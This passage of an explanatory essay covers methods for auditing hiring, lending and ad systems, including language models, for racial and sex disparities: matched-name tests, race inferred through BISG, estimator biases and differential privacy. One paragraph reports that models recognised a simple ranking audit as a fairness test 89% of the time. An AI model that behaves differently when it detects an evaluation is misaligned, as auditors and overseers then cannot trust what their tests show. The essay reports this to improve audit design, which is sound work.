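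The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination, has adopted part of this argument. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workforce. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, Associated Press, 2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their staff. The commission also thinks the reports may raise constitutional concerns, according to IFEBP's *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Data Reporting; Comments Requested* (2026).

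The National Health Law Program (2023) had already answered the constitutional point, arguing that the guarantee of equal protection restricts treating people differently by race, and that collecting data treats nobody differently. An auditor can compare approval rates without telling anyone who approves loans what race an applicant is. This is a good answer to the principle, but it doesn't address Lucas's concern about what managers do once they have seen the figures.

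The main reply to both objections is that people don't correct harms they haven't measured. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups said that ending the reports would deprive the agency of a tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The tax audits are a better illustration, because the IRS selected most of them without using race and changed its methods only after researchers had measured the gap.

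### How matched cases work

An auditor can avoid classifying real people by testing with invented ones. The auditor writes two applications that are identical except for a signal of race or sex, usually a name, then submits both and compares the decisions. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied the method to language models.

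Software is easier to test this way than people are. An employer might notice two identical résumés, so experimenters have to vary other details as well. A language model can evaluate the two versions in separate conversations, with no record of the first when it processes the second.

The method also tests whether a system treats someone differently because of race, which is what opponents of racial classification condemn. It still uses racial categories, since the tester has to decide which names count as Black or White, but it applies them to invented candidates.

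For N pairs, the estimated gap is the average difference between the two decisions:

Gap = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(White) − Yᵢ(Black)] = (W − B) / N

Yᵢ(White) is 1 if the version of candidate i with a White-sounding name succeeds and 0 if it fails. Yᵢ(Black) is defined the same way for the version with a Black-sounding name. W is the number of pairs in which only the White-named version succeeds, and B is the number in which only the Black-named version does. Pairs with the same result for both versions add nothing to the gap.

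Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test 14 language models. They invented four candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, making 24,024 pairs of candidate and advertisement. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Released | Only White-named version advanced | Only Black-named version advanced | Gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
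|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both versions in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396 it favoured the White-named version 953 times and the Black-named version 443 times, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If neither kind of name had an advantage, these 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, with 698 on each side. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance could be chance:

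χ² = (|W − B| − 1)² / (W + B) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-named candidates. Nine favoured Black-named ones, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias reversed its direction. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't examine how any of the models was trained.

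If an auditor reports only the average gap, a value near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b treated the two versions differently in 2,803 pairs, about 12%, but the differences almost cancelled out. It advanced only about 13% of candidates, so for close to half of those it advanced, it rejected the same résumé under a different name. Some of this may be random variation between runs, although the researchers used settings meant to prevent it.

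### When the model recognises the test

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when scoring them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this also happens elsewhere, sending 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, and put 40 names on each. The models scored each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked cases in groups of four.

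None of the 36 comparisons between White names and those of other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, about half the advantage in the charity study. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

To check that their test could find bias, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the emergency rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. They measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a margin of error that included zero, so they could have missed smaller biases. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they could not do so for lending or emergency care.

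The simplest ranking test gave the models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models ranked them equal every time, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in both situations. An auditor therefore can't use a tie between four copies of one application to predict how a model would rank real applicants, whose applications always differ.

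Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing strong and weak applications and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and every place in the list. With this design, only 2% of the models' answers mentioned a fairness test. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as any effect of race or ethnicity they measured.

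Matching also requires care. In one check with reworded instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White-named ones. The researchers then noticed that the two groups' names were on different applications. Comparing the groups on matching applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

### What a name signals

Even a well-matched test measures only how a system responds to the chosen signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals using 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. One request asked whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers indicated that the user was Black by including a name such as Tyrone, rewriting the request in African American Vernacular English, adding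 an earlier chat from a Black user, or stating the user's race. The right answer did not depend on race in any of the requests.

The tests covered three models on the three subjects. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two signals of race moved the answers in opposite directions. An auditor who used one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex. The majority may not be right, since no signal reveals a model's "true" bias, but the disagreement makes it risky to rely on a single signal.

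Results from names rarely contradicted the majority, but they usually showed little difference between Black and White users, possibly because the models often failed to connect the names with race. When asked to guess the race of users with distinctively Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama-3.1 did so 5% to 11% of the time. When a test using names finds no gap, the model may be ignoring race, or it may have failed to infer race from the names.

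A model can also respond to a signal without making such a guess. A third model, OLMo2, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers differed more between the dialect and standard English than the other two models' answers did. Someone who writes in the dialect would get different advice regardless of what the model inferred about their race.

Names also suggest more than race. As Tonneau and colleagues note, they hint at social class, and also at age, because first names go in and out of fashion. If a model marks down a name because it associates the name with poverty, the test will record a racial gap, even though Black applicants whose names lack that association might not be affected. GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap is an estimate for distinctively Black and White names, and many real applicants have neither.

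### When every pair matches and a group still loses

A system can pass every name test and still produce a large disparity. Suppose the lender in the earlier example of 200 applicants approved everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and refused everyone else. It would approve 70% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 40 percentage points. A tester who changed only the name would get the same decision for both versions of every application and report a gap of zero. Changing the address would change the decision, but the tester would need to know where real members of each group live to estimate the disparity between them. Matched cases are therefore better suited to finding intentional discrimination than to finding the unintended disparities that federal credit rules no longer cover.

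In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found disparities in a real hiring system. A name test could not have detected them, because the system's models did not use names. The company that built the system, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, then recommended applicants who played like the staff. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

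Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the White rate, above the 80% that American regulators use as a warning level. But the researchers also examined each position separately, as the regulators' guidelines require. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants was below 80% of the highest group's rate, and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the same was true of 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of their applications.

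Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes the economist Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, on how averages can look balanced when a model selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job. If the warehouse accepts 40 from group a and 60 from group b, and the finance firm does the reverse, both groups have an overall rate of 50%. But in finance, group b's rate is only two-thirds of group a's. Bommasani and colleagues warn that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools appear to allow this kind of pooling across jobs.

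If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. That doesn't prove the system was unlawful, because the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs or of whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

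Many researchers who use invented cases also see a need for audits of real outcomes. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their results do not certify any system in use. Tonneau and colleagues point out that whether a model's responses to names or dialect add up to a real disparity depends on how often people in each group use those names or that dialect. The experts who reviewed Apple's system wanted companies to test products before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. But monitoring real outcomes again requires demographic data. Bommasani and colleagues had no race recorded for about 60% of applicants, and no names from which to estimate it.

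## How far inferred attributes distort the result

A name test can't measure how real applicants fare, and to audit real outcomes, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Where race isn't recorded, the auditor usually has only BISG's estimate, based on surname and address, of the probability that each person belongs to each group. The auditor has to combine these probabilities with data on the loans or jobs people received, and this step can distort the result even when the probabilities are good. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Goldin and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of combining them, using the same North Carolina voters and identical probabilities. The estimated gaps ranged from 21 to 49 percentage points, while the true gap was 55.

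### Counting people whole or in fractions

One common method, the thresholded estimator, assigns each person to at most one group. The auditor picks a cut-off of at least 50%, counts people as members of a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds the cut-off, and leaves out everyone else. With two groups and a cut-off of 50%, this puts everyone in the more likely group. Meta's system for housing ads uses a 50% cut-off. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's outside reviewer acknowledged that the choice might affect the results but accepted 50% as best practice.

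The weighted estimator counts each person fractionally, as the tax-audit researchers did. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group a counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b.

Chen and colleagues use 200 invented loan applicants to show how thresholding can exaggerate a gap. In group a, 70 of the 100 members live in the high-income neighbourhood, while 70 of group b's 100 live in the low-income one. The auditor knows each applicant's address and the racial mix of each neighbourhood, but nobody's race. Weighting gives a more accurate answer than thresholding for the same applicants in both of their examples.

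The lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other has true approval rates of 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding assigns all the high-income applicants to group a and all the low-income ones to group b, which gives rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. It counts 30 loans to group b as group a's, and 30 refusals of group a as group b's. Weighting counts 0.7 of each of the 100 loans towards group a and 0.3 towards group b, which gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%.

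The second example uses the original lender, which approves group b 10 points more often than group a within each neighbourhood. The true overall gap is 10 points in favour of group a, but thresholding gives 46 points (73% minus 27%). Weighting gives group a an approval rate of (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27) / 100, or 59.2%, and group b a rate of 40.8%. The resulting gap of 18.4 points is much closer, but still nearly double the true gap.

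### What the weighted estimator ignores

Weighting treats everyone in a neighbourhood as if they had the same chance of a loan whatever their race. That was true of the first lender and false of the second. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the estimator's only source of error in large samples, provided the probabilities themselves are right. For each group u, the estimated approval rate misses the true one by

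− E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

Here Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, Z is the proxy, such as the neighbourhood, and 1(A = u) is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether members of the group are approved more or less often than other people with the same proxy value. E averages the covariance over all values of the proxy.

In the second example, the covariance for group a in each neighbourhood is the product of the two groups' shares and the 10-point difference in their approval rates, or 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Dividing this by group a's share of all applicants (0.5) and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points. Group b's error is −4.2 points, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too large.

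If the lender had favoured group a among neighbours, the same calculation would have understated the gap by 8.4 points. McCartan and colleagues expect understatement to be the usual error, because race affects people's lives in many ways that surnames and addresses don't capture. If lenders are less likely to approve Black applicants than White applicants with the same surname and address, weighting understates the overall gap.

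Audits of AI systems may be able to avoid this bias. A model normally gives two people with identical inputs the same score, whatever their race. If the auditor estimates race from all the inputs the model uses, the covariance is therefore zero and the weighted estimate has no bias. But BISG estimates race from only a surname and an address. To audit a credit model that also uses income and past repayments, the auditor would need to know how race relates to all of these together, which the census tables used for BISG don't show.

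### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues also tested both estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' stated race. The public records omit surnames, so the team estimated race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract.

Thresholding exaggerated the gap in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. It got the White rate about right but underestimated the other two. Lenders approved Black applicants less often in mostly Black tracts than elsewhere, and a cut-off counts mainly the Black applicants who live in those tracts. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the distortion worse. The share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%, and those who remained were even less typical of their groups.

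The smaller error at 50% doesn't make that cut-off safe, because it came partly from two opposite errors cancelling out. Lenders also favoured White applicants over their Black and Hispanic neighbours, and misclassifying neighbours hides that difference. In other data, the net error might run in the opposite direction.

Weighting understated the same gaps, as the theorem predicts when lenders favour White applicants over their neighbours of other races. For Asian applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, weighting was almost right, while thresholding could err in either direction. These results help to explain why earlier mortgage studies, which used thresholding, found that BISG exaggerated disparities, but they don't show that every use of BISG does so.

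### Enclosing the true gap

If two estimators err in opposite directions, the true value lies between their estimates. The tax-audit researchers relied on this when they paired the weighted estimate with the slope of a straight line. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to other measures, including gaps in true and false positive rates.

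The line shows how the outcome changes as the probability of belonging to group a rises. In the second loan example, applicants in the low-income neighbourhood have a 30% probability and a 27% approval rate, while those in the high-income neighbourhood have a 70% probability and a 73% approval rate. Approval therefore rises by 46 percentage points as the probability rises by 40. Extending the line from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 46 / 0.4, or 115 points, which is impossible because two approval rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

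Let A be 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and let p be the estimated probability of group a. In large samples:

Weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, A | p)] / Var(A)

Regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, p | A)] / Var(p)

The first covariance is positive if group a does better than group b among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to group a. The second is positive if, among people who truly belong to the same group, those with a higher estimated probability do better. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high. When both are negative, the errors are reversed. In either case, the true value lies between the two estimates.

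The table shows the estimators' results for Chen and colleagues' two lenders and for two more invented ones. The last column is the full range of gaps consistent with the totals for each neighbourhood.

| How the lender decides | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Regression | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 | exactly 40 |
| By neighbourhood, favouring group b by 10 points | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 | −14 to 94 |
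| By neighbourhood, favouring group a by 10 points | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | 135 | −6 to 86 |
| By race only: 60% of a, 40% of b | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 20 | −52 to 68 |

In the third row the weighted and regression estimates enclose the truth, as they should. In the second they don't. Group b does better than its neighbours, so the first covariance is negative, but living in the high-income neighbourhood helps members of both groups, so the second is positive. Both estimates are then too high. (Elzayn and colleagues subtract the groups in the other order, which turns the figures into −18.4 and −115, with a truth of −10.)

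Weighting is exact in the first row, where only the neighbourhood matters. In the last row, where only race matters, regression is exact and weighting captures less than a sixth of the gap.

The weighted estimate is 16% of the regression estimate in every row. This ratio equals the variance of p divided by the variance of A. It measures how well the proxy separates the groups, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing anyone's race. With a perfect proxy, the ratio would be 100% and the two estimates would be equal. In the tax study, the weighted estimate was about 60% of the regression estimate, so the bounds were much tighter than the bounds here.

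### What a small labelled sample adds

An auditor can't tell the second row from the third by looking at neighbourhood totals. Elzayn and colleagues distinguish them using a small sample of people whose race is known. The auditor sorts these people into bins of similar estimated probability and checks whether one group does better within each bin. Then, within each true group, the auditor checks whether outcomes rise with the estimated probability. If the average results of the two checks have the same sign, the bounds hold, and the sign shows which group does better.

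The researchers tested these bounds on models that predicted who would vote in 2016 in six southern states where voters state their race. In each state they used 150,000 people and treated race as known for only 1,500 of them. The bounds contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, in every test. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than earlier bounds, and up to 5.5 times in some cases. They also nearly always showed the direction of the gap.

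Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou published the earlier bounds in 2022. Their method combines one dataset linking the proxy to race with another linking it to outcomes, and finds the largest and smallest gaps consistent with both, so it needs no sample that records race and outcomes together. The last column of the table gives the resulting ranges for the four lenders. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) attributes the width of such ranges to the lack of any restriction on how race and outcomes are related among people with the same proxy. In the first row, the range shrinks to a point because everyone in each neighbourhood got the same answer, so there were no differences in outcome to divide between races. With real data, the range can be too wide to use. In the voting tests, it always ran from at least −50 to +50 points.

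Bounds 3.8 times narrower than that are still about 26 points wide. Comparing the two groups directly among the 1,500 labelled voters would be more precise. If 300 of them were Black and the model predicted that about half of each group would vote, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points. The bounds are more useful when the labelled people don't represent everyone else. A direct comparison among North Carolina voters can't supply a national audit rate, but the bounds require only that the two covariances have the same signs nationally as in North Carolina. A voluntary survey could still violate this weaker assumption if the people who answer are unusual enough.

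The bounds also depend on calibrated probabilities. The method still worked when Elzayn and colleagues used imperfectly calibrated estimates, but a larger calibration error could put the true value outside the bounds. They suggest first using the labelled sample to correct the probabilities.

### Surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues get a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Surname then serves as what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that helps to predict the hidden attribute but is related to the outcome only through it. Weighting by BISG probabilities is right under a different assumption, that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname in the same area.

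Suppose that in one neighbourhood, people with a certain surname have a 90% chance of belonging to group a, and lenders approve 58% of them. People with another surname have a 20% chance, and lenders approve 44%. If x and y are the approval rates of groups a and b, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.58

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.44

The only solution is x = 60% and y = 40%. Real data include thousands of surnames, far more than the number of racial groups, so there are plenty of equations.

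Solving these equations is much like fitting the regression line separately in each neighbourhood. This removes the differences between neighbourhoods, which produced the impossible 115-point gap. But chance variation can still produce approval rates below 0% or above 100%. The full method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), avoids this with a statistical model that keeps every rate between those limits and can pool information across areas with few residents.

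They tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, using party registration as the outcome.

| Method | Black–White gap in Democratic registration, in points |
|---|---|
| Stated race | 54.6 |
| BIRDiE | 49.2 |
| Thresholded | 30.5 |
| Weighted | 20.8 |

BIRDiE's estimate of the party membership gap between Black and White people was off by 5.4 points, an error 84% smaller than weighting's 33.8. Thresholding exaggerated the mortgage gaps but understated this one by almost half. Black and White neighbours often belong to different parties, so an estimator that mistakes one for the other understates the gap.

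Using voters' census blocks instead of their counties raised the share whose most likely predicted race was correct from 76.2% to 79.6%, but it improved the registration estimates only slightly. Better guesses about individuals therefore don't guarantee a better estimate of the gap. McCartan and colleagues warn against adding first names carelessly. First names make the guesses more precise, but parents' choices of name can reflect income and education, so a first name is more likely to be related to the outcome within a racial group.

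Surnames can also be linked to the outcome within a racial group. A lender that marks down applicants for their surnames breaks BIRDiE's assumption, so the method is poorly suited to measuring the name-based discrimination that matched applications can detect. The assumption can also fail when a racial category is broad. Among Asian Americans, for example, a surname may indicate Indian or Vietnamese origin, and incomes differ between the two groups. *ℓBISG* (2026), which introduces a way of predicting race from lists of names, derives a formula for the bias that arises when surname and outcome are linked within a group.

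An auditor can't test the assumption without knowing people's race. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin, allowing for origin in the model, and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the assumption is more credible. Testing the method on party registration may also make it look better than it is, because race divides American voters more sharply than it divides loan applicants, for example.

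### Real skew that disappears in an ad audit

Outside auditors of advertising platforms have even less information, because a platform reports only totals for each ad. Their standard method is to run two ads, such as one for hip-hop and one for music in general, at the same time for the same audience and compare who sees them. Anything that affects both ads equally, such as how many people are online, cancels out, so any remaining difference points to the platform's algorithm.

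The auditor has to build an audience that is half Black and half White. A few states publish voters' race, but elsewhere the auditor must infer it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) proves that inference errors do not distort the result on average if the algorithm is unbiased. If it is biased, the errors always make the bias look smaller.

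Suppose the algorithm delivers the first ad to Black users 13% less often than it should and to White users 13% more often, and treats the second ad neutrally. In a correctly labelled audience, Black users make up 43.5% of those who see the first ad and 50% of those who see the second, a skew of 6.5 points. If the auditor instead infers race using BISG with a 50% cut-off, some labels will be wrong. In Imana and colleagues' sample of North Carolina voters, half of the people labelled Black this way were not Black, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. With these error rates, the measured skew shrinks to about 2.2 points. If about 2,000 people see each ad, the auditor needs a difference of roughly 2.6 points to rule out chance, so the audit would miss a bias it would easily have caught with accurate labels.

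Imana and colleagues propose a correction in which the auditor measures the error rates on voters whose race is known, calculates how much skew would produce the observed totals, and adjusts the totals before testing them. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, uncorrected audits missed skews of about 4 to 13 points that accurate labels would have revealed, while corrected audits detected them.

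The correction, which the team hasn't yet tried on live ads, assumes that the algorithm responds to people's true race and that the auditor knows the error rates exactly. The team defends the first assumption by noting that Meta's delivery system uses detailed records of behaviour that track race more closely than BISG does. But if an algorithm responded to neighbourhood, BISG would share its errors and might exaggerate the skew. The correction also enlarges chance differences along with real ones, and its significance test doesn't allow for uncertainty in the error rates, so some of the extra detections could be false alarms.

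The researchers recommend a stricter cut-off where the audience is large enough, because mislabelling fewer people hides less of the skew. The same advice would have been harmful for the mortgage data, because the applicants who passed a strict cut-off lived in places where approval rates were unusual for their group. The ad model rules out such variation within a group by assuming that the algorithm treats everyone of the same race alike.

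Meta's own system, which measures the racial balance of housing ads with the same 50% cut-off, may understate imbalances in a similar way. Imana and colleagues say this needs separate study, since Meta doesn't use paired ads.

### New problems for regulatory tests

Regulators and companies often fit a regression that controls for legitimate influences, such as a driver's accident record, and includes estimated race as another factor. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that using estimated race makes each group's estimated effect a mixture of several groups' true effects.

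Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 for insurance and White drivers $1,000, and a fifth of those labelled Black are White. The group labelled Black then pays $1,160 on average, so the gap appears to be $160 instead of $200. But if the mislabelled White drivers live in mostly Black areas where insurance is expensive and pay $1,300, the group's average rises to $1,220 and the gap appears larger than $200.

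Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions when they linked the stated race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums. Mistakes in estimated race were related to the racial mix and wealth of each ZIP code, and were still related to premiums after the usual controls. They had only one premium figure per ZIP code, so their data could not show whether insurers charged Black and White neighbours different prices. The findings matter for tests such as the one in Colorado's draft rule for life insurers.

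Assigning people to single groups also makes results look too certain. In Kurbucz's main simulation, assigning everyone to their most likely group produced a confidence interval that was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time. The interval was too narrow because the calculation ignored the uncertainty in the group assignments, and a larger sample would have narrowed it further around the wrong value. Kurbucz shows how to calculate this distortion from the probabilities and other data the auditor has, without knowing anyone's true race. To interpret the result as the error in an estimate of the true gap, the auditor must still assume that the probabilities are calibrated and have no further connection with the outcome once true race and the controls are known.

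Federal credit rules still prohibit criteria that stand in for race, and lenders face a different problem when they look for them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) finds that using estimated race makes true stand-ins look weaker than they are, so a test with an unadjusted threshold may miss them. The test fails altogether when the criterion is also an input to the estimate. A lender can't use BISG to find out whether ZIP codes track race among its applicants, because BISG already uses their addresses to estimate race.

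A company can also remove the measured gap without removing the real one. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model whose results are unrelated to people's most likely group may still treat the true groups differently. For example, a lender might approve exactly half of the applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. In the high-income neighbourhood, it accepts 40 of the 70 applicants from group a and 10 of the 30 from group b. In the other, it accepts 20 of the 30 from group a and 30 of the 70 from group b. Thresholding, weighting and regression all give a gap of zero when group is inferred from neighbourhood, although the true approval rates are 60% for group a and 40% for group b.

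Elzayn and colleagues try to prevent this when they train models to meet a fairness target. They require the regression estimate to stay below the target, and they use the labelled sample to keep both covariances the same sign so that the estimate remains an upper limit. Their models met the target on new data in all 12 tests, while three alternative methods met it once in total.

### When error inflates a gap and when it hides one

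Errors in inferred race tend to inflate the measured gap when outcomes vary with the names and addresses used to infer race, and to shrink it when outcomes differ by race among people with similar names and addresses. Mortgage approvals varied in both ways, so thresholding overstated the gap and weighting understated it. Party registration differed so much between Black and White neighbours that both methods understated the gap.

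Weighting is easier to reason about because its error depends only on how outcomes differ between groups among people with the same proxy. An auditor who has good reason to think that members of a disadvantaged group do worse than other people with the same proxy can treat a weighted estimate as a minimum. In the Ally case, the CFPB counted borrowers fractionally. If it calculated the 0.29-point difference in interest rates the same way, and minority borrowers paid more than White borrowers with similar names and addresses, the true difference was larger than that, whatever the error in the number of Black borrowers.

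The distinction also affects which kind of discrimination an audit is likely to find. A lender that rejects Black applicants and accepts similar White neighbours is discriminating in the way the federal credit act still forbids, and weighting can miss most of the resulting gap, as in the last row of the loan table. A policy based on income or location resembles the first row, where thresholding more than doubles the gap. If a lender discriminates by surname or address because it never sees race, the outcomes depend on the proxy, and weighting can measure the gap well.

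Sometimes an auditor can recover only the direction of a disparity, not its size. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber riders and drivers by Aaron Rieke and others, in which disparities estimated from inferred race were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but the estimates were still useful for finding which group was worse off. The direction may be enough to justify an investigation, but it can't support a claim for damages or show that a company has met a numerical target.

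LinkedIn's tests rely on weighted estimates, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that errors in BISG can carry through to the results. They leave better calibration for LinkedIn's members to future work. LinkedIn could use the survey answers it already has from some members to check whether outcomes differ by race among people with the same estimated probability. Those who answered hold more senior jobs than other members, so the check would be more convincing if it gave the same result at every level of seniority.

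## What noise and missing answers cost, and who must still be trusted

LinkedIn's survey answers are an imperfect check on its race estimates, because the company randomly changes some of them to protect members' privacy and most members never answered. Any audit that asks people about themselves is likely to face both problems. An auditor can calculate how much the random changes distort a result, because someone chose how often to make them, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply would have said.

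### How an exact total exposes a person

Suppose an employer uses multi-party computation to count the disabled staff in an office of 100 people, and the total is 12. One person leaves, nobody joins, and a second count gives 11. Anyone who sees both totals and knows who left can infer that this person is disabled, even though the cryptography kept every individual answer hidden during both counts. A minimum group size wouldn't have helped, because both totals cover about 100 people. Rounding to the nearest ten, as the Dutch statistics office did for the student grant audit, hides most such changes, but if the count fell from 15 to 14, the rounded total would still drop from 20 to 10.

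Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each result. A way of publishing results, M, is differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy, no result can be much more likely with someone's record than without it. The privacy parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

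For a count, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, so each time an error grows by one, its probability falls by a factor of e^ε. One person changes the true count by at most one, so their record changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the factor is about 1.65. A colleague who thought there was a 50% chance that the person who left was disabled could then be at most 62% sure of it after seeing both noisy counts.

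The protection weakens with repetition. If the employer publishes ten counts that include the same person, each with fresh noise and an ε of 0.5, the combined ε can reach 5, and e⁵ is about 148. An observer could average the ten figures to cancel out most of the noise. An organisation that wants to monitor a system every month therefore has to fix a total ε and divide it among the reports, which means adding more noise to each one.

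### Small groups lose the most accuracy

Laplace noise with a scale of 2 has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. If a group has 40 members and the auditor knows its size, an error of 2.8 in the number approved shifts the approval rate by about 7 percentage points. In a group of 4,000, the same error shifts it by 0.07 points. About one time in twenty, the noise exceeds six people, which shifts the smaller group's rate by more than 15 points.

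The gap between two groups includes the noise from both. If each group has 40 members, the gap's standard deviation is 10 points, as large as the disparity in the earlier example of 200 loan applicants.

The effect of the noise shrinks in proportion to the group's size, while chance variation in the sample shrinks only with the square root of that size. The noise therefore hardly matters in large groups. It does the most damage to small minorities and to combined groups such as older disabled women, whom an audit may be especially meant to protect. But an exact figure for a small group is also the easiest to use against one of its members.

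Unlike the errors in inferred race, noise averages zero and has a publicly known size, so an auditor can include it in the margin of error.

### Adding noise before anyone collects the answers

Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* compares two places to add noise. In the central model, an organisation collects everyone's true answers and adds noise to the totals, so people have to trust it with their data. In the local model, each person's device adds noise to the answer before sending it, so the organisation never receives the true answers.

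The simplest local method is randomised response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s. Suppose each person's phone reports the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. If the true share of people who would say yes is π, the share who appear to say yes is

0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

If 40% of the recorded answers are yes, then 0.5π is 0.15 and the true share, π, is 30%. The auditor learns the share for the group, but each individual keeps some deniability because only 56% of those recorded as a yes are truly a yes.

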